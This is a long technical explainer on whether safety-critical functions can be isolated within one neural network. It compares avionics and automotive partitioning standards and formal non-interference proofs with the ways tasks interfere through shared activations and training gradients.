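# Can safety-critical functions be isolated inside a single learned model?

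## What does it mean to isolate a safety-critical function?

A safety-critical function is one whose failure can injure or kill someone. Isolating it means designing the system so that no other part can disrupt it. Consider a car with a single neural network that processes images from its front camera. One output marks pedestrians and is used by the emergency brake, while another marks free parking spaces for display on the dashboard. An error in the parking output only inconveniences the driver, but an error in the pedestrian output may cause the car to hit someone. The two outputs share the camera, the chip and most of the network's computation. Isolating pedestrian detection therefore requires ensuring that neither the parking feature nor a later update to it can make pedestrian detection worse.

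A mixed-criticality system is a computer or model that runs functions whose failures differ in severity. Here, pedestrian detection is the protected function, meaning that the other functions must not disturb its behaviour. Aircraft and car makers have long experience of protecting programs from one another on the same machine, but much less experience of protecting functions from one another inside the same trained network.

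### Separate and shared computers

The simplest way to keep functions apart is to give each its own computer. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a study for the US aviation regulator and NASA, described the airliners of the time as having separate computers for the autopilot, flight management system, yaw damper and cockpit displays. Avionics engineers call this a federated architecture. A fault in one function stays in that function because the functions share almost nothing. They exchange data, but engineers can design each function to detect and tolerate erratic data from the others.

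Separation means that every function needs its own computer, usually in several copies so that it survives a hardware fault, and every copy adds weight, takes up space and needs power, cooling and maintenance. Rushby put the total for the major functions of a large transport plane at up to 50 processors. Even so, one faulty processor could keep the plane on the ground, because a working processor in another function could not replace it. Separation could also reduce safety. Engine thrust and pitch angle affect each other, but the autothrottle managed thrust while the autopilot managed pitch, and in turbulence each kept disturbing what the other controlled. Rushby traced some of the modes that confused pilots to this artificial division.

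The alternative, called integrated modular avionics in aviation, is to run many functions on one shared computer. This saves hardware and lets functions work together, but it also gives faults new ways to spread. A faulty function might monopolise the processor, overwrite another function's memory or send a wrong command to another function's actuators. A program can do little to protect itself when the machine it runs on is corrupted. The shared computer therefore needs partitions, each with memory, processor time and outputs that the others cannot disturb. Rushby's standard was that partitions should protect functions from one another as well as separate computers would.

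Without partitions, a fault in a minor program could reach a critical one and cause a crash. Developers must therefore give the minor program the same scrutiny as the critical one, which makes it expensive. Rushby's example was the autopilot, whose software generally had to meet Level A, the strictest level of the aviation guidelines then in force. This requirement discouraged engineers from adding anything inessential, including features that would have improved safety, such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot.

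### Safety grades in cars

The car industry grades its functions under ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). The grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), run from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. Functions that need no safety grade are marked QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary good engineering practice. An ASIL specifies how rigorously engineers must develop and test something, and is not a measured failure rate.

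Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains how engineers determine the grade. They imagine a malfunction in a driving situation and score it on three scales: severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), exposure to the situation from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequent), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). If the scores add up to 10, the grade is ASIL D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives QM.

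In the camera network, pedestrian detection might be graded ASIL C. A missed pedestrian can be fatal (severity 3), city driving is very frequent (exposure 4), and a driver who is watching the road can often brake in time (controllability of perhaps 2), for a total of 9. If the car drives itself, nobody is ready to brake, so controllability rises to 3, as Schildbach expects for automated vehicles generally, and the grade becomes D. A wrongly marked parking space injures no one, so its severity is zero and the feature is QM.

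According to AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that specifies a common software architecture, the ISO standard gives developers two options when the two functions share a computer. They must either build all the software to the highest ASIL present or show that the lower-graded parts cannot interfere with the higher-graded ones. The German industry association's guideline, ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), calls these options "Maximum ASIL Design" and "Mixed ASIL Design", and compares mixing ASILs without further measures to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link.

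Maximum ASIL design needs no partitions, but it multiplies the development work and makes it hard to use third-party software whose history nobody can check. Even ASIL D software can contain errors, and nothing in this design physically stops them from spreading. Mixed ASIL design limits the extra development work to the parts that need it and the mechanism that separates the parts, but it makes the software more complicated and somewhat slower. Carmakers still want mixed designs. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025) names the ability to run applications from QM to ASIL D side by side as the most important design objective for safety engineers.

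For the camera network, the first option would mean treating the parking feature as safety-critical and holding its training images, tests and every update to the pedestrian detector's standards. A company might accept that for one extra feature. It would be much less attractive for a network that serves twenty features, and unrealistic for a general-purpose language model, most of whose abilities nobody specified. That leaves the other option, which requires a definition of interference.

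### Cascading and common-cause failures

Failures can be connected in two ways. In a cascading failure, one element's failure makes another fail. For example, if the parking program writes past the end of its own memory and overwrites a table that the pedestrian detector needs, the parking program's failure makes the detector fail. In a common-cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail. *ALFRED* (2021), a paper on fault analysis, models a radio-controlled car that relies on two ultrasonic sensors for emergency braking. One battery powers both sensors, so when it dies, both fail, and neither failure causes the other.

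Freedom from interference is the absence of cascading failures between elements that could violate a safety requirement. Independence also requires the absence of common-cause failures that could violate one, so freedom from interference is the weaker property. The parking program that overwrites the detector's table violates both. The two ultrasonic sensors are free from interference because no fault in one spreads to the other, but they are not independent because a common cause can make both fail.

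The safety consultancy exida points out that freedom from interference rules out only cascading failures that violate a safety requirement. If a crash in the parking feature also crashes the music player, no safety requirement is violated and the property still holds. The property also applies between functions of the same grade, so two ASIL D functions can lack freedom from interference, although in practice the concern is nearly always that a low-graded function will disturb a high-graded one.

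The wording of the definitions has changed slightly between editions. The first edition (2011) limited cascading failures to elements of the same "item", meaning the vehicle system under analysis, and treated cascading and common-cause failures as mutually exclusive. ISO's current second edition (2018) allows a cascading failure to cross from one item to another and notes that it can be the root cause of a common-cause failure. This would happen if a parking program corrupted a table used by both the pedestrian detector and its backup. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes the 2011 definition of freedom from interference and reports that the 2016 draft of the revision did not differ significantly. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software vendor's glossary, defines independence in terms of "dependent failures", which include both cascading and common-cause failures. A new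 edition is in preparation. The comment period on a working draft of the vocabulary for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026) closed in March 2026, and in October ISO opened a ballot on the draft of the part about supporting processes.

Which property an engineer needs depends on what the functions do for each other. Parking and pedestrian detection merely live together, so freedom from interference is enough. Independence becomes necessary when two elements back each other up, as in ASIL decomposition, where two lower-graded elements jointly meet one high-graded requirement. A short calculation shows why. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, considers two protective barriers that fail on demand with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, plus a shared cause that defeats both with probability *q*cc. The probability of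 losing both is then

*P* = *q*cc + (1 − *q*cc) · *q*₁ · *q*₂.

If two barriers each fail once in a thousand demands and share no cause of failure, both fail together once in a million. A shared cause that disables both once in a hundred thousand demands makes joint failure eleven times as likely. Almost all of the risk then comes from the shared cause, so improving either barrier hardly helps.

### The parts of a neural network

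A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training instead of from a programmer. The numbers it computes from a particular input, such as a camera image, are called activations. In normal use, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

The computation proceeds in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a further list of weights *b* and applies a simple non-linear function *f*, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

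*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*).

The result *y* is the input to the next layer. Each entry of *y* is the activation of one artificial neuron.

Training starts from random weights. The developers choose a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones, and an algorithm computes how the loss would change if each weight *w* changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

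*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and a large training run repeats the step many thousands of times. If the loss is the sum of a pedestrian loss and a parking loss, then the step for any weight that both outputs use is the sum of two steps, one for each task.

A camera network that performs several tasks usually has a backbone and heads. The backbone is the large stack of layers that every task shares, and it turns the image into activations that represent edges, shapes and objects. Each head is a small output network for one task. The car in the example has a pedestrian head and a parking head on one backbone. The heads look rather like partitions because they have separate weights, but nearly all the computation they depend on happens in the shared backbone.

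Language models, and many newer vision networks too, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, called tokens, which for text are words or parts of words. It keeps one long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, so that "it" can take up the meaning of an earlier noun. MLP blocks (for "multilayer perceptron", an old name for a simple layered network) process each token's list by itself, usually with two layers of the kind just described. With *h* for the stream, a pair of blocks does this:

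*h* ← *h* + attention(*h*), then *h* ← *h* + MLP(*h*).

Every block takes its input from the same stream and adds its output back to that stream. The arithmetic does not reserve any part of the stream for one function.

This makes it difficult even to say which part of the network is the pedestrian detector. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how machine learning fits the car standard and found this to be one of the hardest points. The standard assumes a stable architecture of components that an assessor can take one by one. A single network that does the whole job from sensor data to steering command has no such components. An analyst may find parts with distinct functions in the trained network, but those parts emerged in training, and slightly different training images can rearrange them arbitrarily. Even the same images can produce networks that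 behave alike but differ widely inside. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging such end-to-end designs. An argument for isolation that relies on where a function sits in one trained network may also no longer hold after retraining.

Ordinary partitioning still keeps the music player out of the memory that holds the network's weights. But the operating system treats the whole network as one program, so it doesn't protect one part of the network from another.

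### Protection and containment

People who talk about isolating something inside a model may mean quite different things. The camera network represents control and perception functions, such as detecting pedestrians, holding a lane or keeping an aircraft level. Such a function has its own output, and engineers can say at least roughly what it should do. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, but a test with labelled images is easy to imagine.

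In a language model, the protected function may be a safety behaviour, such as refusing to help someone build a bomb. The model's other abilities and later training can threaten this behaviour. For example, the model may stop refusing after a customer adapts it to a new task. Refusal has no output head of its own. It is produced as text through the same output as recipes and computer code, and it has to respond to whatever the user asks the rest of the model to do. Isolating refusal therefore means that other functions can supply it with information but cannot weaken it, just as an aircraft's computers can still exchange data when their functions are isolated.

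A developer might also want to isolate a hazardous capability. For example, everything a model has learned about making a pathogen more dangerous could sit in one removable module, so that the public version can go without it while vetted researchers keep it. The concern here is that the knowledge will turn up outside its module, not that the rest of the model will disturb it.

Pedestrian detection and refusal need protection from the rest of the model, and a hazardous capability needs containment. To test protection, an engineer changes everything else in the model and checks that the protected function behaves as before. To test containment, the engineer deletes the module and checks that the capability is gone, that it does not return after a little retraining, and that the remaining functions still work. A module can have one kind of isolation without the other. Rushby considered partitions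 that would protect a main function from its auxiliary programs but not the auxiliary programs from the main function. Similarly, a network could keep outside influences away from a module while the module's contents spread to the rest of the network.

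## How is non-interference established for ordinary software?

Rushby called his requirement for partitions the Gold Standard. Under it, a partitioned system should contain faults as effectively as an idealised system in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals and communicates with the others only over dedicated lines. The idealised system is a reference system, a real or imagined system with a separate computer for each function, which engineers compare with the shared system.

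The comparison also means that partitions only have to address the hazard that sharing adds, which is that a design or programming error in one function can affect another. The Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost this way when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. A processor failure stops every function running on it, but partitions don't have to prevent this because each function would be just as vulnerable on a processor of its own. The remedy for hardware failure is to run copies on several processors.

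The Gold Standard gives designers of a shared computer a clear target, but it helps the programmers who write the individual programs much less, because nobody can test software on an imaginary computer. Rushby therefore gave an alternative form, which he credited to engineers at the avionics maker Collins. It states that software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another.

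The alternative form lets engineers certify one partition while the others are empty. If nothing in the other partitions can affect a pedestrian detector, it behaves the same whatever they contain. Its supplier can test it on the real shared computer with the other partitions empty, or with small stand-in programs that supply the data it expects. The results still hold after someone installs a parking program in another partition, or replaces that program with a faulty new version. Each supplier tests its own partitions, and the company that assembles the system combines the evidence. Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, calls this incremental assurance.

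### Memory, time and messages

Rushby divided the task into spatial and temporal partitioning. Spatial partitioning ensures that software in one partition cannot change another partition's code or private data, or command its private devices. Temporal partitioning ensures that software in one partition cannot affect the service that another gets from shared resources, including the speed, regularity and duration of that service. Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone (2022), in *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors*, found similar explicit requirements for both memory and timing in the aviation guidelines DO-178C, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 and ISO 26262.

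A piece of hardware called the memory management unit usually keeps the partitions' memory separate. Ordinary programs run in a restricted mode, in which this unit uses a set of tables to check or translate every memory address they access. Only the kernel, the small core of the operating system, can change the tables. It sets them so that the partitions' memory areas overlap only where two partitions exchange messages. If the parking program computes a wrong address and tries to write into the detector's memory, the hardware blocks the write. The kernel also saves the processor's registers when it suspends a partition and restores them when that partition resumes, so the detector continues from where it stopped.

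Engineers can also put the checks into the program itself, by adding instructions before any memory access they could not prove safe in advance. Rushby cited a slowdown of only 4 per cent for this technique, called software fault isolation, but every program needs its own analysis, whereas a memory management unit and its kernel need to be analysed only once.

The simplest way to divide time is a fixed schedule, which might give the detector 20 milliseconds in every 100. When a partition's slot ends, a timer returns control to the kernel, even if the program is stuck in a loop. But the stuck program may still be holding a device that other partitions need. Rushby's solution was to put a separate management partition in charge of any shared device, so that no other partition holds it directly. Signals from devices can also take up a partition's time. If a button press meant for the parking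 program interrupts the processor during the detector's slot, the detector loses a little of its time. Under a strict fixed schedule, such signals have to wait until the partition that needs them is running.

Messages may travel only along channels the designers have authorised. Each pair of communicating partitions needs its own buffer, because otherwise partition A could overwrite a message B left for C. The receiver must still handle whatever the sender writes. The Clementine spacecraft was lost after a software fault sent garbage over an unchecked data bus and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

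All these mechanisms place a small trusted part of the system between the programs and whatever they share. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1998), a study for NASA, requires this mediation to be complete, tamper-proof and assured. Complete means that no program can bypass the kernel, and tamper-proof means that no program can alter the kernel or its data. Assured means that the kernel contains as little as possible and meets the regulator's requirements for the most critical function on board.

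Because the trusted part checks every access, engineers can leave the parking program out of the isolation argument. They examine the kernel and its supporting hardware, and their conclusion covers any program that might run in the other partitions. The kernel therefore has to be small, since the safety of all the partitions depends on every feature added to it.

### Non-interference in symbols

Non-interference, the formal version of "unaffected", comes from computer security. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed it in 1982 as a condition that stops one user from learning anything about the activity of another user whose information is secret. It can also express protection from disruption, since a program that has no influence on another cannot disturb it.

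Let *w* be a sequence of instructions, some from program *u* and some from program *v*. Let *S*(*w*) be the state of the computer after it has executed *w*, and let *O*(*s*, *v*) be the outputs that *v* can see in state *s*. Finally, let *P*(*w*, *u*) be the sequence *w* with all of *u*'s instructions removed. As Di Vito paraphrases the condition, *u* does not interfere with *v* if, for every sequence *w*,

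*O*(*S*(*w*), *v*) = *O*(*S*(*P*(*w*, *u*)), *v*).

Non-interference requires that the outputs of *v* be the same whether or not *u*'s instructions run. Researchers have since defined a version that considers training data instead of instructions.

Suppose *u* is the parking program and *v* is the pedestrian detector, and each stores one number in memory. The table traces four instructions, first with a separate memory cell for each program and then with a fault that gives both programs the same cell.

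| Instruction | Separate cells | One shared cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *u* stores 3 | *u*'s cell holds 3 | cell holds 3 |
| 2. *v* stores 5 | *v*'s cell holds 5 | cell holds 5 |
| 3. *u* adds 1 to its number | *u*'s cell holds 4 | cell holds 6 |
| 4. *v* outputs its number | output is 5 | output is 6 |

Removing *u*'s instructions leaves only the second and fourth, and the detector then outputs 5. In the full run, it also outputs 5 if the cells are separate, so this sequence passes, but it outputs 6 if the cell is shared, so the condition fails.

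A test can easily miss such a fault. Di Vito describes two programs that each read a sensor, add 1 and send the result to an actuator, but store their results in the same memory location by mistake. The first program reads 7 and the second reads 12. If one finishes before the other starts, the actuators correctly receive 8 and 13, so an engineer who tested only this schedule would find nothing wrong. But if the second program runs after the first has stored its 8 and before the first has sent it, both actuators receive 13.

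The condition therefore has to hold for every possible sequence, and there are infinitely many of them. Proofs get around this by considering one instruction at a time. Rushby lists three requirements, which use the idea of two states "looking the same" to *v*, meaning that they agree on everything *v* can observe:

- If two states look the same to *v*, an instruction from *v* produces the same output in both.
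- If two states look the same to *v*, they still look the same to *v* after the same instruction has run in both.
- An instruction from *u* leaves the state looking the same to *v* as before.

Suppose the full sequence and the shortened one run side by side from the same starting state. When *u* executes an instruction, it runs only in the full sequence, and the third requirement ensures that it changes nothing *v* can read. When *v* executes one, it runs in both, and the second requirement keeps the two states looking alike to *v*. The states therefore still look alike to *v* at the end, however long the sequence, so the first requirement makes *v*'s outputs equal. In the faulty example, the parking program's addition breaks the third requirement because it changes a number that the detector can read.

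### Partitions that communicate

Most functions on a real vehicle need data from other functions. Suppose a speed program sends the car's speed to the pedestrian detector, which uses it to decide how early to warn the brakes. Removing the speed program's instructions changes the detector's output, so the strict condition fails even though the system is working as designed. Di Vito concluded that strict non-interference was too strong for avionics, where partitions must be able to communicate in controlled ways. Writing exceptions into the condition was possible but risked exempting too much.

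Di Vito returned instead to the comparison with a federated system, in which each program has its own processor. In the simplest model, the programs exchange no messages. Let *C* be the list of all the instructions that the shared computer executes, let *run* give the list of results they produce, and let *keep* pick out the entries that belong to one program *a*. The requirement is

*keep*(*run*(*C*), *a*) = *run*(*keep*(*C*, *a*)) for every program *a*.

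On the left, all the programs run on the shared computer, and the engineer then picks out *a*'s results. On the right, *a*'s instructions run alone, as they would on a separate computer. The sensor programs fail this comparison under the bad schedule because no computer running the first program alone could turn a reading of 7 into an output of 13.

To allow messages, Di Vito gave the imaginary separate processors a common message store, managed by the kernel. An ordinary instruction can use only its own partition's memory, while a message command can also use the store. Each partition must compute the same results on its separate processor as it does on the shared computer. The speed program may therefore influence the detector by sending it a speed, as it could on separate processors, but not by overwriting the detector's memory. Di Vito used a proof assistant to prove that the results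 match if every command reads and writes only the resources assigned to its partition.

This proof does not rule out the kernel putting a message in the wrong channel before delivery. To address that, Di Vito reversed the model and compared one shared kernel with a set of imaginary kernels, one for each channel. If the results are equal, the channels do not interfere with one another, but the messages could still be wrong. The models cover spatial separation but not timing.

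Rushby had a further reservation about borrowing from security, which is concerned with whether information can flow at all, while partitioning is concerned with what harm the flow can do. Two partitions can safely take turns with the same scratch memory if each assumes nothing about what is in it at the start of its turn. A security engineer would object that the second partition could read what the first left behind. That is usually harmless to a safety-critical function, which is at risk when another partition changes its data. Cesarano and colleagues note that DO-178C accordingly requires, at a minimum, that partitions be prevented from writing outside their own memory, and does not require protection against eavesdropping.

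### The seL4 proof

Di Vito's proofs are about designs, and a programmer can still make a mistake when turning a design into code. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues closed much of this gap in *seL4* with a machine-checked proof about the 8,830 lines of C that make up the general-purpose seL4 kernel. They assumed that all the software in the partitions was malicious and working together to break the rules.

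Their condition changes a partition's contents instead of deleting its instructions. It compares two runs that start with the same values in everything the detector is allowed to depend on, but with different contents in the parking partition. If the parking partition has no permission to send information to the detector, the detector's partition must be in the same state in both runs after any number of steps. Murray and colleagues chose this form because seL4 runs its partitions on a fixed schedule, so the number of steps each partition has taken can be public and only the contents need to stay private. Permission can also be one-way, so that the detector can send information to the parking program but the parking program cannot affect the detector.

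An earlier project had spent about 25 person-years proving that the C code does only what a simpler, abstract description of the kernel allows. Murray and colleagues could therefore prove their condition for the abstract description and carry it over to the code. This took a further 51 person-months. The work revealed routes for information to leak that surprised even people who had worked with the kernel for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object only when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that discarded its own reference could find out whether another partition still held one. The solution was to keep a spare reference where no partition can reach it.

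The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, 450 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel are correct. It covers a single processor and requires a correct initial configuration, in which channels between partitions are permanent, the timer is the only device that may interrupt, and no device can write to memory directly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later described a proof that the kernel's binary correctly implements the C code, so engineers no longer have to trust the compiler.

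The information-flow proof does not cover timing. A partition can overrun its slot by calling the kernel just before the slot ends, and partitions can affect each other's speed through a shared cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Murray and colleagues list remedies, such as emptying the cache at every switch or dividing it between partitions, but these reduce performance, and the right compromise depends on where the system will be used.

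### Interference on multicore chips

The cache problem became much harder when chips began to contain several processors, or cores. On a single core, a fixed schedule ensures that partitions never run at the same time. On a multicore chip, the detector can run on one core while the parking program runs on another. Even if each has its own memory and time slot, they still compete for the same cache and the same connection to main memory. The parking program cannot change the detector's data, but it can delay the detector's answer, which for an emergency brake can be as bad as a wrong answer.

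Aviation regulators call such a route an interference channel. EASA, the European regulator, defines it in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) as a property of the platform that may cause interference between software applications or tasks. The FAA issued the American counterpart, *AC 20-193*, in January 2024. Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems, says the two documents are substantially identical and build on a 2016 position paper. It also says that DO-178C, published in 2011, did not deal with contention between cores.

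Finding all the channels is difficult. Wind River, another operating-system maker, warns that multicore platforms tend to have more of them than engineers first expect. Besides the shared memory hardware, its *Mitigation of interference in MC processors* (2024) lists heat and the mechanisms that keep the cores' copies of data consistent. *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026) still describes multicore processors as a challenge for highly critical aerospace systems.

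Regulators responded by accepting a weaker property. Rapita Systems quotes the 2016 position paper, under which time partitioning is robust if no partition uses more than its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. The other partitions may slow the detector down as long as it still meets its deadlines. Engineers have to demonstrate this by analysing execution times while the other cores generate interference, so testing timing with the other partitions empty is no longer enough. They can also design the system to reduce interference. Ruiz, in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, recommends assigning each task permanently to one core, using fixed priorities, and coordinating tasks in a simple way.

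An isolation proof covers only the routes for interference that its model includes. In the multicore case, the memory protection worked as designed, but interference came through hardware that was assumed to be harmless in the older argument.

### What makes the argument possible

Engineers who isolate ordinary software start from a list of resources. They know which memory addresses, devices and time slots belong to the detector because they assigned them. Di Vito's access rule is meaningless without that assignment, and the problems with multicore chips arose where the list was incomplete.

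They also have a boundary that hardware and a kernel enforce while the system runs. The memory management unit checks the parking program's accesses on every run, including in situations that no tester imagined. Rushby stressed that this matters greatly for software because its behaviour can change abruptly between two similar situations, so a successful test of one is little evidence about the other.

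Finally, editing one program does not change the code of another. A developer can correct the parking program and install the new version without altering the pedestrian detector, so the evidence gathered about the detector still applies to the one in the car. But if the two functions share a neural network's backbone, retraining it to improve parking can change the weights that pedestrian detection depends on.

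## By what routes can functions inside one network interfere?

Functions that share a network can interfere with each other at runtime or during training. Runtime interference happens through the activations for a particular input, while the weights stay fixed. Training-time interference happens when learning or updating one function changes weights that another depends on. The table lists the routes and their nearest counterparts in ordinary software.

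| Route | When it acts | Nearest software counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Training | A code library that several programs call |
| Shared activations | Running | Memory that every program can overwrite |
| Normalisation and attention | Running | None: processor cores compete for a memory connection, but this delays an answer without changing it |
| Limited expert capacity | Running | A full message queue that drops new messages |
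| Shared numerical precision | Running | None in most programs, where each number keeps its own scale |
| Shared hardware | Running | The same route: a faulty chip affects every program on it |

### Interference while the network runs

The heads of the camera network cause no runtime interference. The parking head receives the backbone's output and sends nothing back, so deleting it would leave every pedestrian output unchanged. The two functions can interfere inside the backbone, where parking and pedestrian features pass through the same layers.

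Functions in a transformer can interfere through the residual stream, which all blocks share. Suppose the stream has only two entries, and one block adds (3, 0) to signal a pedestrian, which a later block detects by reading the first entry. If a parking block adds (0, 4), the later block still reads 3, but if the parking block adds (−1, 4), the later block reads 2. Training doesn't require the two signals to stay separate, and networks often represent more features than the stream has dimensions, which forces some features to overlap. If the two functions were separate programs on an ordinary computer, the memory management unit would block the parking program from writing to the pedestrian program's memory.

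Normalisation lets one signal weaken another even when they use separate entries. Transformers usually rescale the stream before each block to keep its overall size steady. In a simplified version, the network divides every entry by the stream's length as a vector. The stream (3, 4) has length 5, so the pedestrian entry, 3, becomes 0.6. If the parking signal grows from 4 to 12, the length rises to about 12.4 and the rescaled pedestrian entry shrinks to 0.24, even though its original value is still 3. A real stream has thousands of entries, so only an unusually large signal has this much effect.

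Attention similarly turns token scores into shares that add up to 1, with each share proportional to *e* raised to the token's score. If a token showing a pedestrian scores 2 and a background token scores 0, the pedestrian gets 88 per cent of the attention. Adding a parking sign token that also scores 2 cuts the pedestrian's share to 47 per cent.

In a mixture-of-experts network, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, and tokens that arrive after it is full skip it or go to another expert. Tokens about parking could therefore fill an expert before tokens about pedestrians reach it. When a server processes several users' requests together, the competing tokens may come from another user's request.

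Functions can also interfere through shared numerical precision. To save memory, engineers often store activations as whole numbers from −127 to 127, with one scale for each group of activations. If the largest activation in a group is 1.27, each step on the scale stands for 0.01, and a pedestrian signal of 0.4 is stored as 40. If a parking signal in the same group reaches 127, each step stands for 1, and the pedestrian signal rounds to zero.

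A faulty memory cell that holds a backbone weight can corrupt both functions at once. This is a common-cause failure, so it matters most when one function is supposed to back up the other. Timing is often less of a problem than on multicore chips, because a camera network without a router does the same amount of arithmetic for every image. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) describes a driving model with one backbone and four heads. The backbone and the path-planning head take 43 milliseconds, and everything else adds less than 3 milliseconds.

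### Why training is a deeper break with software

If the weights are fixed, engineers can at least test the network that will run in the car. Further training produces a different network, because a single training step can change every weight in the backbone, and those weights are in effect the program code of every function that uses them.

The nearest comparison to functions sharing weights is programs sharing a code library. When a library routine changes, programmers can read the change, look up which programs call the routine and keep the old version for the safety-critical program. But a training step makes small changes to millions of weights, with no record of which functions each change affects. Memory protection doesn't prevent this interference, because the training program has permission to write to all the weights.

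Calculus gives the size of the effect for a small step. Let *L*_A be the loss of task A, which is pedestrian detection, and let *g*_A be its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each shared weight. If the weights *w* move by a small amount Δ, then

*L*_A(*w* + Δ) ≈ *L*_A(*w*) + *g*_A · Δ,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A training step on task B, parking, moves the weights by Δ = −*η* *g*_B, where *η* is the step size. Substituting this gives

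change in *L*_A ≈ −*η* (*g*_A · *g*_B).

If the dot product is positive, learning to find parking spaces also improves pedestrian detection. If it is negative, pedestrian detection gets worse. If it is zero, there is no effect to first order, meaning when only the slopes are considered.

Suppose a network has two shared weights, and the loss gradients are *g*_A = (1, 0) for pedestrian detection and *g*_B = (−0.5, 1) for parking. A gradient step on the parking loss with *η* = 0.1 raises the first weight by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.1. Both changes help parking, and its loss falls by about 0.125. Pedestrian detection depends only on the first weight here, and raising that weight makes it worse. The dot product of the gradients is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, so the pedestrian detection loss rises by about 0.05.

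### Projecting out the conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative. Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes the part of B's gradient that conflicts with A's:

*g*′_B = *g*_B − (*g*_B · *g*_A / |*g*_A|²) *g*_A.

In the example, this gives (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The new step doesn't change the first weight, so the first-order change in A's loss is zero. Parking still improves, but by 0.1 instead of 0.125. PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict. It also adjusts A's gradient to avoid interfering with B, but an engineer protecting pedestrian detection would omit that adjustment.

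The method helps a network learn many tasks at once. On a benchmark of 50 robot manipulation tasks, Yu and colleagues used it to train one network to perform about 70 per cent of them, while ordinary joint training achieved fewer than half. But the method doesn't guarantee that one task won't interfere with another.

One reason is that the calculation ignores curvature. Suppose A's loss is flat along the second weight at the current point but curves upwards on both sides, with a second derivative of 2. The projected step of −0.1 then raises A's loss by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01. Smaller steps leave smaller errors, but training takes many thousands of steps and the errors need not cancel.

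The gradient also depends only on the images used to compute it. Suppose none of them shows a pedestrian in unusual clothing, and the loss on an image of one has gradient (1, −1). The projected step raises this loss by 0.1, twice the average increase that the projection prevented. Safety engineers worry most about images like this one, but because they are rare, they contribute little to the average gradient.

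Developers usually pass the projected gradient to an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight and adds momentum from earlier steps. The final step can therefore conflict with A again.

The theory behind PCGrad offers limited protection. Yu and colleagues' main convergence theorem covers two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which neural networks generally don't have. It also concerns the sum of the two losses, so A may get worse if B improves by more. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. PCGrad works well only if it handles the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right. Researchers still use variants of it. *Dynamic Soft Embodiment Grouping for Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning*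 (2026), on training one controller for several kinds of robot, adds a version that first scales the gradients to equal length, because plain PCGrad can be sensitive to differences in their size.

### Task conflict in driving networks

A task can do worse in a joint network than in a network of its own, which researchers call negative transfer. In *RMT-PPAD*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this for three driving tasks: detecting vehicles, marking the drivable road and marking lane lines. They trained separate networks and a joint one on 10,000 road images and tested them on 2,000 others. The joint network found 83.6 per cent of lane-line pixels, compared with 85.3 per cent for the separate network, and its main vehicle-detection score was 76.9, compared with 77.5. The score for marking the drivable road was 91.0 in both cases. The gradients of the tasks often pointed in conflicting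 directions, as expected from the derivation. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between training runs.

*MAESTRO* (2025) found larger losses with a different set of three tasks on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Moving from separate networks to a simple shared backbone lowered the object-detection score from 33.8 to 32.7 and the road-map score from 47.5 to 43.5. The change also cut computing time from 406 to 220 milliseconds, which shows why carmakers want to share a backbone. A more elaborate design, which filters the shared features separately for each task, scored higher than even the separate networks, at 36.4 for detection and 51.3 for maps.

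The smaller experiments behind that design come closest to the case of a developer who improves one feature of an existing product, and in them each improvement to one task made the other slightly worse. Adding the filter for maps only raised the map score from 40.3 to 44.0 but lowered the detection score from 31.3 to 30.8. Adding it for detection only raised the detection score from 31.3 to 32.6 but lowered the map score from 40.3 to 39.1.

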